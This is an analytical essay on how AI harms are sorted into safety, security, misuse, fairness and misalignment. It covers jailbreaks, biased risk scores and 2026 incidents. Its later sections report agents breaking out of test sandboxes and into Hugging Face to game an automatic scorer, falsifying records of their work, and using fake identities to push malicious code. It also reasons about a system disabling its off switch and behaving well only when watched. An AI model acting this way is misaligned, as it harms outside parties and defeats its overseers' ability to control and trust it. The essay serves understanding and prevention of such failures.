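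Google DeepMind's plan is partly in line with the critics' view. Shah and colleagues would first test whether a model has the capabilities needed for severe harm, and add safeguards only if it does. One of their two arguments for releasing a model is "inability", meaning that the model could not help with severe harm even if a user got past every refusal. The other is that red-teamers have tried hard to defeat the safeguards and found it difficult enough.

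But the claim that jailbroken answers are useless applies only to particular models, and it goes out of date. AISI found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean about 34 percent of the group using models. Carrying out a protocol takes much more than writing one. Still, a developer who waited until models gave dangerous answers before learning to protect refusals would have started too late.

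Qi and colleagues are therefore more convincing about what to research, and their critics about which jailbreaks to worry about. OpenAI uses both standards in the Astra system card. It scores its fixed jailbreak test by whether the model refused, and its repeated-attack test by whether the answer could meaningfully help someone do harm. A model that responded to a jailbreak with confident nonsense would fail the first test but could pass the second.

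### Misuse

Misuse, unlike a jailbreak, need not involve an attack on the AI system. For example, a man could ask a chatbot for a warm, grammatical letter from a grandson who has lost his wallet abroad, then send it to two hundred pensioners. The chatbot would be working as its makers intended, since a real grandson might ask for the same letter. As with other crimes where AI is only the tool, this is a security problem by the intent test and a safety problem by the direction test.

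Lin and colleagues divide misuse by its cause. They count unintended harm as misuse and put it under safety, as when a patient relies on medical advice that is wrong because of gaps in the training data. They put deliberate exploitation under security, as when an attacker gets past a model's filters to produce malicious code or disinformation. The letter to the pensioners would presumably also go under security, although it involves no attack on the system.

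Qi and colleagues argue that addressing malicious use requires both safety and security research. Malicious use opposes the aim of safety, and safety researchers developed alignment training partly to deal with it. That training works on a criminal who asks plainly and accepts the refusal, but a determined criminal will try to get around it, so security researchers have to make the refusal hard to bypass. Qi and colleagues add that early red-teaming seldom considered determined criminals, and they want testers to specify which kind they have in mind.

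Shah and colleagues treat misuse as a separate area, in which the adversary is the user rather than the AI system. They list training a model to refuse as a defence against misuse, provided the model also resists jailbreaks. The table below applies their definitions to much smaller crimes than those their plan is meant to prevent.

| Case | Lin and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
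|---|---|---|---|
| A patient follows wrong medical advice | Safety | Safety | Most likely a mistake |
| A fraudster asks openly for help, and the model complies | Security by intent, though the model's reply is also an alignment failure | Safety | Misuse |
| A fraudster uses a jailbreak | Security | Security for the refusal, safety for the victims | Misuse |
| A fraudster obtains an innocent-looking letter | Security by intent, but no attack | Safety, by who is harmed | Misuse |

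Shah and colleagues' scheme classifies all three frauds the same way, which suits a reader who wants to count them together. It also specifies whose intent matters, by measuring everything against the developer's. The word "alignment" leaves this open, since a model that writes the letter is doing what its user intends and so is, in one sense, aligned with the fraudster.

The stronger reason for a separate category is that much of the remedy involves neither aligning the model nor defending it. Any refusal policy that stopped the wallet letter would also turn away worried grandsons. But a company might notice one account producing two hundred versions of the letter, and a bank might delay the pensioners' transfers. Shah and colleagues propose monitoring of this kind, along with restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, protecting the weights from theft, and using AI to strengthen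 society's defences, for instance by finding and repairing flaws in critical infrastructure before criminals exploit them. They would also like to remove dangerous knowledge from models, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, and it might remove useful knowledge as well.

AISI doubts that safeguards can prevent all misuse, partly because the cost of building a model with any given capability keeps falling, so someone will eventually have one without safeguards. It still values strong safeguards on the leading models because they give governments and companies time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

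Developers do not classify misuse consistently. Anthropic counted "misuse robustness" among the measures in its alignment assessment of Sonnet 5. OpenAI's Astra system card covers openly harmful requests under model safety and jailbreaks in a separate section on robustness. OpenAI also strengthened Astra's protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". Treating the two together makes sense for some defences, because a monitor can interrupt a break-in whether a user or the model started it.

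A court might need to know whether a model lacked safeguards or a user broke through them. Qi and colleagues suggest that under American law a company that released a model with no safeguards could, with some caveats, be liable for the harm that followed. If the company had followed best practice and a user got past the safeguards with an attack, a judge might find that the attack broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company would have a further defence because nobody has settled what best practice against jailbreaks is. A pensioner who lost her savings to a scammer posing as her grandson could then be left with a claim only against the scammer, whose real identity she doesn't know.

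## Fairness and harms with neither an accident nor an attacker

A model that helps a court, bank or hospital make decisions about people can treat one group worse than another even when it works as intended and nobody attacks it. Amodei and colleagues left such outcomes out of their work on accidents. Lin and colleagues place them within safety as an ethical risk, and Qi and colleagues place them there as part of alignment. Qi and colleagues also describe fairness researchers as a separate community whose work may be needed for safety, but they do not discuss it.

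Lin and colleagues compare safety research to structural engineering, and reducing bias to making a building accessible. Their comparison describes a harm without a malfunction, because a building with steps at its only entrance can be structurally sound and built as designed, yet a person in a wheelchair cannot get in.

Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, trace the separation between AI safety and fairness research to their origins. AI safety grew out of fears that AI could endanger humanity. Fairness research began among people who study data mining, and grew after a journalistic investigation of risk scores in American courts and legal arguments about discrimination. As Dean and colleagues describe the fields, safety researchers want systems that learn people's preferences by observing them, so that designers don't have to decide what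 matters. Fairness researchers take standards that institutions already claim to hold and try to express them in a form that a computer can apply. This difference makes it awkward to treat fairness as part of alignment, because someone who knew everybody's preferences would still have to decide whose to satisfy when they conflict.

### A score that works as intended

Suppose a court uses a score to predict which defendants will commit another crime. The court scores 1,000 people from each of two groups. Half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend, and these shares are the groups' *base rates*. In both groups, 80 percent of the people the score flags as high risk do reoffend (its precision), and the score misses 20 percent of those who reoffend.

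| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend, and the score flagged them | 400 | 160 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Do not reoffend, but the score flagged them | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score flags anyway. It is four times as high in group A. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a gap of this kind is unavoidable. Write *p* for the base rate, PPV for the precision, FNR for the miss rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The share of a group that the score flags correctly is *p*(1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the share that it flags wrongly is *p*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who do not reoffend, gives

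FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Only the first factor differs between the groups. A better score would lower both rates, but as long as precision and the miss rate were equal across the groups, the ratio would stay four to one unless the score produced no false accusations.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe replied that its high-risk scores were equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both were right. In those records, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of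 white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed fewer of the Black defendants who reoffended, which widened the gap.

How much a false positive hurts depends on what the court does with the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which everyone flagged as high risk gets the same sentence and everyone else gets a shorter one. If the sentences were 12 months and 2 months, people in group A who would not have reoffended would serve on average 10 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.5 months more than their counterparts in group B. But some American courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble, and there a false positive might mean an unnecessary course of counselling.

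The court could remove the gap, but this would make other outcomes worse. It could raise the threshold for flagging people in group A until the false positive rate fell to 5 percent, but if precision stayed at 80 percent, the score would identify only 100 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 400. Or it could flag more people in group B at random, while dropping enough correct flags to keep the miss rate at 20 percent. Both error rates would be equal across the groups, but only half of group B's flags would be correct. Wrongful flags in group B would rise from 40 to 160, harming 120 more people with no benefit to group A.

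Researchers disagree about which kind of equality matters. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to agree is that a flag in the example gives a judge equal reason to worry about a defendant from either group. A defendant from group A who will stay out of trouble might reply that the score is four times as likely to flag him as a defendant from group B who will also stay out of trouble. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the choice depends on the use. For a medical screening test that leads to a second look, equal miss rates may matter most. For detention, equal false positive rates matter, because a false positive means someone is detained needlessly. A doctor reading a clinical score needs it to mean the same thing for every patient.

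The conflict can be milder than in the example. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models nearly satisfied several measures at once. If group A's base rate were 22 percent instead of 50, its false positive rate would be 5.6 percent against group B's 5, and few people would complain. Compromise is much harder when the base rates are as far apart as 50 and 20 percent.

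Base rates may also change, because people respond to how institutions treat them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, use this to avoid the conflict. In their mathematical model, an institution first equalises the error rates, partly by changing some decisions at random. It then adjusts the penalties or rewards for each group until both groups comply with the rules at the same rate, which makes precision equal too. However, the institution may have to fine one group more than the other for the same classification. Penn and Patty call this a new kind of unequal treatment, though they also find many circumstances in which it is unnecessary.

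### Between accident and intent

The extra false positives are not an accident in Amodei and colleagues' sense, because they need not surprise anyone. Anyone who knows the base rates can calculate the false positive rates in the example before a court uses the score. The score also works as its designers intended, and more careful engineering would not remove the conflict between the measures. The false positives are not the result of an attack either, since nobody has tampered with anything and the score's confidentiality, integrity and availability are intact.

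The intent test is hard to apply here because "unintended" can mean either that nobody wanted a result or that nobody foresaw it. Everyone concerned might foresee the extra false positives and still wish there were fewer. Lawyers use finer categories. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone helped to write, lists five: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence (a side effect that the person should have foreseen) and accident. A court that adopts the score after working out its error rates by group is closest to oblique intent, while one that never looked at those rates is arguably negligent.

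The direction test avoids this difficulty. The harm falls on people outside the system, so it counts as a safety problem. But a safety engineer who counts total harm sees 140 wrongful flags among 2,000 people and has no particular reason to ask how they divide between the groups, which is what fairness research studies.

### Bias that is easier to classify

In many other cases of unfair treatment, something has gone wrong or someone has misbehaved. The base rates in the example might be wrong, for instance. ProPublica counted a high-risk defendant as a false positive if the police did not arrest him again, so its data measure arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest people from one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from those arrest practices.

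Bias from poor data is usually an accident. Amodei and colleagues mention "poorly curated training data" as one cause of accidents. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) collects cases of bias from several industries. In healthcare, models that read chest X-rays missed disease more often in patients from poorly served groups, and a system for managing patients' health gave Black patients the same risk scores as white patients who were less ill. It seems unlikely that anyone wanted either error.

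Bohdal and colleagues worry that such errors will grow, because biased decisions produce some of the data used to train the next generation of models. If a biased model leads to longer prison sentences for one group, people in that group may find it harder to get work after release and be more likely to reoffend, so the next model learns that the group is more dangerous. Bohdal and colleagues assume that this bias compounds, so if each generation of models amplified it by 10 percent, five generations would amplify it by 61 percent. They have not estimated the real rate, and their further claim that biased AI could combine with climate change to cause social unrest is speculative. The feedback loop does suggest that a group's base rate is not simply a fixed fact about the group, since earlier decisions may have helped to produce it.

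Discovering a bias can also change how its harm is classified. According to Bohdal and colleagues, people often notice a bias only after a system has been in use for years, when replacing it is expensive. If a hospital learns that its system is biased and keeps using it, the hospital can no longer call the harm unexpected.

An attacker can cause much the same disparity between groups as poor data. Lin and colleagues describe an attacker who poisons training data to skew a medical model's diagnoses. If the attacker altered only the records of patients from one ethnic group, the model would miss more disease in that group. Checking error rates by group would reveal the disparity but not whether poor data or an attack caused it. After an attack, the hospital would need to trace the altered records and find out how someone gained access to them. Collecting more data by the same route might only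 add more altered records.

An organisation can also discriminate on purpose. Suppose an insurer trains a model to charge members of one religion more. The harm is intended, but the insurer owns the model and may operate it, so nobody has attacked the system. This is misuse, like the fraudster's use of an innocent-looking letter, except that here the owner is responsible. A security team would not help the customers, because its job is to protect the insurer's model from outsiders, perhaps including a journalist trying to find out how the model sets prices.

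| Case | Intent test | Direction test | Who could put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data with too few patients from one group | Safety | Safety | The developer, with better data |
| An outsider poisons one group's records | Security | Security for the model, safety for the patients | The hospital and its security team |
| An insurer deliberately overcharges one group | Security by intent, but no attack | Safety | Regulators and courts |
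| An accurate score and unequal base rates | Unclear | Safety | Whoever decides how to use the score |

Under the direction test, the harm to people in all four cases counts as safety. This puts the insurer's customers in the same category as people harmed by a badly chosen dataset, though an engineer could help only the second group.

### Structural harm

Unequal base rates often have causes that no developer controls, such as schooling, housing and policing. Some writers call such harm "structural", but they mean different things by the word.

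Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object to the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a system failed or a person abused it. The usual remedies are then to make the engineer more careful or to restrict the malicious user more tightly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than who set it off.

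Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one account, which historians still debate, this helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. If that account is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe while working as intended. AI might also contribute to a war by helping states find one another's hidden nuclear missiles. A government that feared losing its missiles would be under pressure to use them early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI.

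Existing structures can also make AI more dangerous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the fatal Uber crash in Tempe as an example, which Raji and Dobbe discussed as a failure of safe exploration. The car detected the pedestrian early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have been under the same pressure.

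The Uber crash still looks like an accident, so *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. On that view, it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risks are structural. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah is concerned that the word "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people readily call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them.

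Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not count ordinary bias as structural, and mention "accidental algorithmic bias" as a risk that single companies can appropriately deal with. A single court can deal with only part of the problem with its score. It cannot change the base rates, but it can decide which errors to equalise, or use the score to offer help instead of imposing detention. Calling the whole problem structural would excuse the court from making those choices.

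Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, uses "structural harm" for something closer to discrimination. In his main example, an AI system rejects a job applicant for reasons that correlate with her gender or race, although this is not apparent. He argues that the system may have passed quality control, because nobody asked for a check on every factor that might correlate with gender. There was no security failure either. He calls the harm misalignment, since the system does not reflect the public's view of which reasons are acceptable.

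He worries most that nobody will notice the harm. The applicant has to prove that the system wronged her, but the evidence is inside that system, which gives no reasons for its decisions. He distinguishes three things a company could disclose: its code and training data, the objective it gave the system, and a justification for each decision. A company that discloses none of them might still call its product safe because the product has had no visible failures. He fears that this label will make harmful systems respectable, such as racist predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing, and software that keeps gig workers' pay low to increase a platform's profits. He calls these systems intentionally harmful, though a platform that underpays drivers is probably trying to make money and accepts their poverty as a side effect.

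Deepak P. takes "safety" to mean little more than software testing and protection from hackers, which is narrower than most definitions in use. Lin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues would both count the applicant's case as safety, and Google DeepMind's plan classifies a very similar case, the biased lending system, as misalignment. His evidence that talk of safety has already weakened regulation is also thin, since it is largely a comparison of the wording of a draft European law with a later press release. These objections don't affect the point about visibility. Comparing rejection rates by group could expose the bias even if no applicant complains, but only if the company keeps the figures and lets somebody see them.

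### Should safety cover every harm?

One response is to widen safety to include all these cases. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition covers harms whether or not anyone intends them, so the biased X-ray model, the poisoned records and the discriminating insurer would all be subjects for AI safety. Much of security would be too, though perhaps not all of it. A thief who copies a company's model harms the company, but the harm does not come from the AI system unless he uses it.

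Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject two narrower conceptions of AI safety. On the *catastrophic conception*, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic risks from future systems. On the *engineering conception*, it is a branch of safety engineering, and research counts as AI safety only if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. They think many researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked, but in practice treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal.

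They judge each of the three conceptions by whether it explains why the work that everybody already calls AI safety belongs together, and whether using it would help reduce harm.

On the first standard, they argue that the catastrophic conception would exclude plainly central research. Work on interpretability and robustness mostly uses present systems, and its methods are not specific to catastrophes. Large and small harms can also have the same cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training data contained such material. The engineering conception would exclude proposals to license powerful models and philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power.

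Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply the second standard by imagining three research communities, each organised around one of the conceptions. The broad community ranks projects by how much harm it expects them to prevent. The other two first discard some projects because of their subject or method, and so can be expected to prevent less harm. The catastrophic conception also encourages gatekeeping. Two teams might run nearly the same experiment on a present-day model, but only the team that already believes in catastrophic risk would describe its result as a lesson about future systems. Only that team's work would then count under the catastrophic conception.

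Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the charge that this definition is trivial by pointing out that even it leaves some research out. Much work on power and legitimacy is about who has the right to decide, whether or not anyone is harmed. Accountability research is often meant to bring justice to people a system has already harmed. Some people value explanations for their own sake. A defendant may want to know why a score flagged him even if the answer will not change his sentence or improve the score. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that the dispute over whether fairness can be measured bears on whether fairness research is about reducing harm.

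The court's score suggests that some of it is not. Wrongly flagging another 120 people in group B would equalise the error rates and increase the harm. Hardly anyone would recommend that, but it shows that equality and harm reduction are separate aims. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Even the broadest conception of safety therefore covers only part of fairness.

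Another objection is that such a wide field would lose focus. Lin and colleagues warn that unclear terms can dilute research efforts, and Qi and colleagues report that members of a US advisory panel disagreed over whether to expand the definition of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a version of this objection, that catastrophic risks would get less priority. They reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and that the broad community will still rank it first if it prevents more harm than other work. They suspect that it does not prevent more harm.

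This reply assumes that people in a broad field would rank projects well. The imagined community does best largely because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that it ranks projects by the harm they prevent. Real reviewers would have to compare a small and disputed chance of a global disaster with a measurable number of wrongly refused loans, and they have no agreed way to do it. They might favour whatever is easiest to measure or whatever their friends work on. In medicine, a cardiologist's indifference to skin disease does little damage as long as somebody else decides how much money each specialty gets. A narrow research field could be equally harmless if its funder also considered the harms outside it.

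The broad conception is more persuasive about whom to consult than about how to organise research. An official who asks "AI safety experts" about a system for allocating housing needs someone who understands discrimination, whatever that person's field is called. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want work on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and think AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams. That could help where the problems have a common cause, as with hate speech and bomb instructions. It would do less for the court staff, who need to decide which errors are worse, or for the insurer's customers, who need legal help.

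## Long-term AGI safety and systems that act like attackers

Long-term AGI safety counts as safety under the intent test because no developer sets out to build a system that escapes human control, so any harm from an escape would be unintended. The direction test gives the same result because the harm would fall on people outside the system. Lin and colleagues also classify it as safety. The association is so strong that some people use "AI safety" to mean only catastrophic risk.

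Researchers in long-term AGI safety think a capable system with a slightly wrong goal might look for weaknesses in whatever stood in its way, hide what it was doing and resist correction. Unlike a flood or a blurred camera, this kind of accident resembles an attack, so research on it has a lot in common with research on attacks.

A system can act like an attacker without malice. Suppose it chooses whichever plan is most likely to finish its task. Left alone, it would finish 90 percent of the time, but there is a 30 percent chance that its supervisors will switch it off first. Its chance of finishing is then 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent. A plan that starts by disabling the off switch raises this to 90 percent. The system will choose that plan unless its designers have made something count against it.

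### Why average results say little

Testers often estimate a failure rate by running a system many times on typical cases. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 runs without a failure give a tester reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the test cases resemble real use.

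A capable system with the wrong goal could violate both assumptions. Suppose it can tell in 2 percent of real jobs that nobody is checking its work, and it misbehaves only in those. Its failure rate in use is then 2 percent, 20 times the limit the tester calculated. Another 30,000 tests would not reveal the problem if the system recognised them all as tests.

Runs can also affect one another if copies of a system exchange information. Suppose each copy has one chance in 1,000 of escaping its test environment. Among 1,200 copies, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent, and if that copy can tell the others how it escaped, they can all do the same. Even with a correct estimate for each copy, the developer also needs to know how much a successful copy could help the others.

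This is the main argument for analysing misaligned systems by the worst they could do. The developer looks for the most damage the system could cause with its tools if it tried. That requires a threat model that treats the system as the adversary and sets definite limits on what it knows and can reach, because no precaution would be enough against unlimited abilities. Under the method test, this part of long-term AGI safety therefore belongs to security.

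### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of hidden text, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them away from other systems. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full abilities.

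METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of what happened next. METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and records. They found that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

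OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

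Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could have completed. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. If OpenAI had given the same models short, solvable tasks, it would probably have seen very little of this behaviour.

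The average also depends on which runs are included. The 700 agents in the attack were at most a few percent of those that OpenAI started. But METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. Someone who knew only the first figure would have expected far fewer of these agents to join.

OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 showed an interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. An AI system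 assigned these labels. METR did not have time to check them carefully and found the two motives hard to tell apart.

On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score by cheating. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read the records of their work and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked another company largely to get around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

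The findings about the agents' reasoning call for some caution. The investigators had over a thousand very long records to read, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. OpenAI also had the right to remove confidential material from the published report. The size of the operation is better established than the agents' motives, because the investigators could trace most messages to the agents that wrote them.

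### Whose intent counts

In the Hugging Face breach, the developer, the user and the system may each have had a different aim, so the intent test has to be applied to each of them separately.

OpenAI, the developer, wanted to measure its models' abilities and calls the models' actions unintended. Its staff were also the users, since they set the tasks. They asked for an attack only on a practice target and only through a specified flaw, and METR reports that the instructions made this clear. No person intended the attack on Hugging Face, so only the agents could have intended it.

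| Case | Did the developer want the harm? | Did the user? | Did the system pursue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car fails to see a pedestrian in fog | No | No | No |
| A fraudster jailbreaks a chatbot | No | Yes | No |
| An insurer builds and uses a model to overcharge one religion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No | No | Yes, as a way to get a score |

The intent test has to count users' intent as well as the developer's. Otherwise the fraud would be classed as an accident, as would nearly every other crime that people commit with someone else's software. Whether the test should also count the system's intent depends on whether a system can intend anything. Google DeepMind's category of misalignment doesn't depend on the answer, since it covers even a biased lending model.

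The case for speaking of a model's intent rests on how the agents behaved. When one route failed, they tried others to the same end. They also recognised limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. Sometimes an ethical objection changed what an agent did. One agent asked the others whether it should email a real researcher to request access to some data. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first seems to have dropped the idea. One agent refused to join the attack at all.

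Someone trying to stop an AI system that acts like an attacker will do better by asking what it is trying to achieve than by treating each action as a random fault. People already think this way about a guard dog that has learned to open a gate. They can say that the dog is trying to get out, and choose a better latch, without a theory of what goes on in its head.

There are also reasons to be wary of the word. An agent's written reasoning is a product of training and may not accurately explain its actions. Many agents had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them, and seemed to join in the hope that something useful would turn up. Other agents were also sending them requests and assignments, which METR thinks they may have taken for instructions. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, so some of what looks like a conspiracy may have been the model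 cooperating out of habit when it shouldn't have.

Another worry is that talk of a model's intent will make the company seem less responsible. A firm that built a model, removed its filters and gave it impossible tasks could conveniently say that "the model decided to do it." But the firm can still be responsible whatever the model intended, just as an owner is responsible for a dog that opens gates.

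Some of the disagreement arises because saying that a system "intends" something can mean that it pursues an end, that it knows people would object, or that it deserves blame. There is strong evidence that the agents pursued an end. There is also fairly good evidence that they could recognise a forbidden action, though it assumes that their written reasoning is accurate. Neither report shows that they deserve blame, but a company can choose its defences without settling that question.

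Keeping these meanings apart also helps in assessing an early account of the breach. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI didn't know it was hacking, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's later findings contradict Fortune's claim but not Carreira's. The agents knew they were somewhere they should not be, but they were looking for information and had no apparent interest in doing damage. If legal terms apply to them at all, they intended the break-in, and the trouble it caused Hugging Face was closer to a known side effect.

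### The same event from two sides

OpenAI and Hugging Face would classify the breach differently, even if they agreed on every fact.

| Test | From OpenAI's side | From Hugging Face's side |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Safety, if only people can intend things | Security in practice, because it could not know who or what was behind the break-in |
| Direction | Safety for the harm to Hugging Face, unclear for the harm to OpenAI's own systems | Security |
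| Method | Security | Security |

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until July 20. For about a week, Hugging Face had no way of knowing the intruder's intentions. It had to close the same holes and replace the stolen credentials whether the intruder was a criminal gang or a badly trained model. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials its agents had taken, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

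The direction test works much better for the victim than a definition of attack that requires a person's intent, because it depends only on whether the harm came from outside. Under the intent requirement, Hugging Face was never attacked, even though outsiders had its private code, and no security team could work with that definition.

The direction test is less clear for OpenAI. The harm to Hugging Face is a safety problem, since OpenAI's system hurt another company. But the agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. If "the system" means the agents, this is also a safety problem, because they harmed something outside themselves. If it means the whole test environment, the agents attacked it from inside.

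OpenAI changed its description of the Hugging Face incident as it learned more. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the breach on July 21 in a notice filed under "Security", with "security incident" in its title. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five weeks later, describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The technical report published the same day has separate chapters of lessons for security and for alignment, and concedes that agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". OpenAI plans to specify in advance which security, safety and alignment staff must respond when a model misbehaves.

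Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs in the weeks before the breach and failed to act on them. On June 27, for example, a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later, agents overloaded a shared service until it failed. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. By July 8, agents had reached the internet through a different weakness.

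OpenAI had sensibly repaired the service, but it had not changed the models or removed the impossible tasks. An alignment researcher looking at the same records might have asked why the agents kept trying to get out. This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the agents' communication was.

### The AI Security Institute's test runs

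Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience later that month. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs, involving seven models, in which agents tried to solve a security challenge on a practice network. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in the same run out of 35. The remaining five models did nothing similar in their combined 44 runs, but by the rule of 3/*n*, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 7 percent. The runs also affected one another, because one agent left instructions in public that later agents found and used. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour would be in other conditions.

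No agent escaped from its sandbox in these tests. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Some had also received faulty instructions that made them think they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. These conditions make it harder to tell what the agents knew, and AISI is unsure when they understood that they were acting in the real world and how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. An agent that thinks a person is a character in an exercise may see deceiving that person as part of the task.

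The deception went further than in the Hugging Face breach. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

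OpenAI's agents had mostly tried to deceive the scorer. METR found that at least 20 percent of those it studied were clearly interested in altering the records of their own work, and about 7 percent managed to falsify small parts of them. It found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide anything from people. The clearest signs were innocent-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious changes at Hugging Face. The software maintainer's experience suggests that human reviewers can't rely on seeing what an agent is doing, though a developer might have concluded that they could from the OpenAI case alone.

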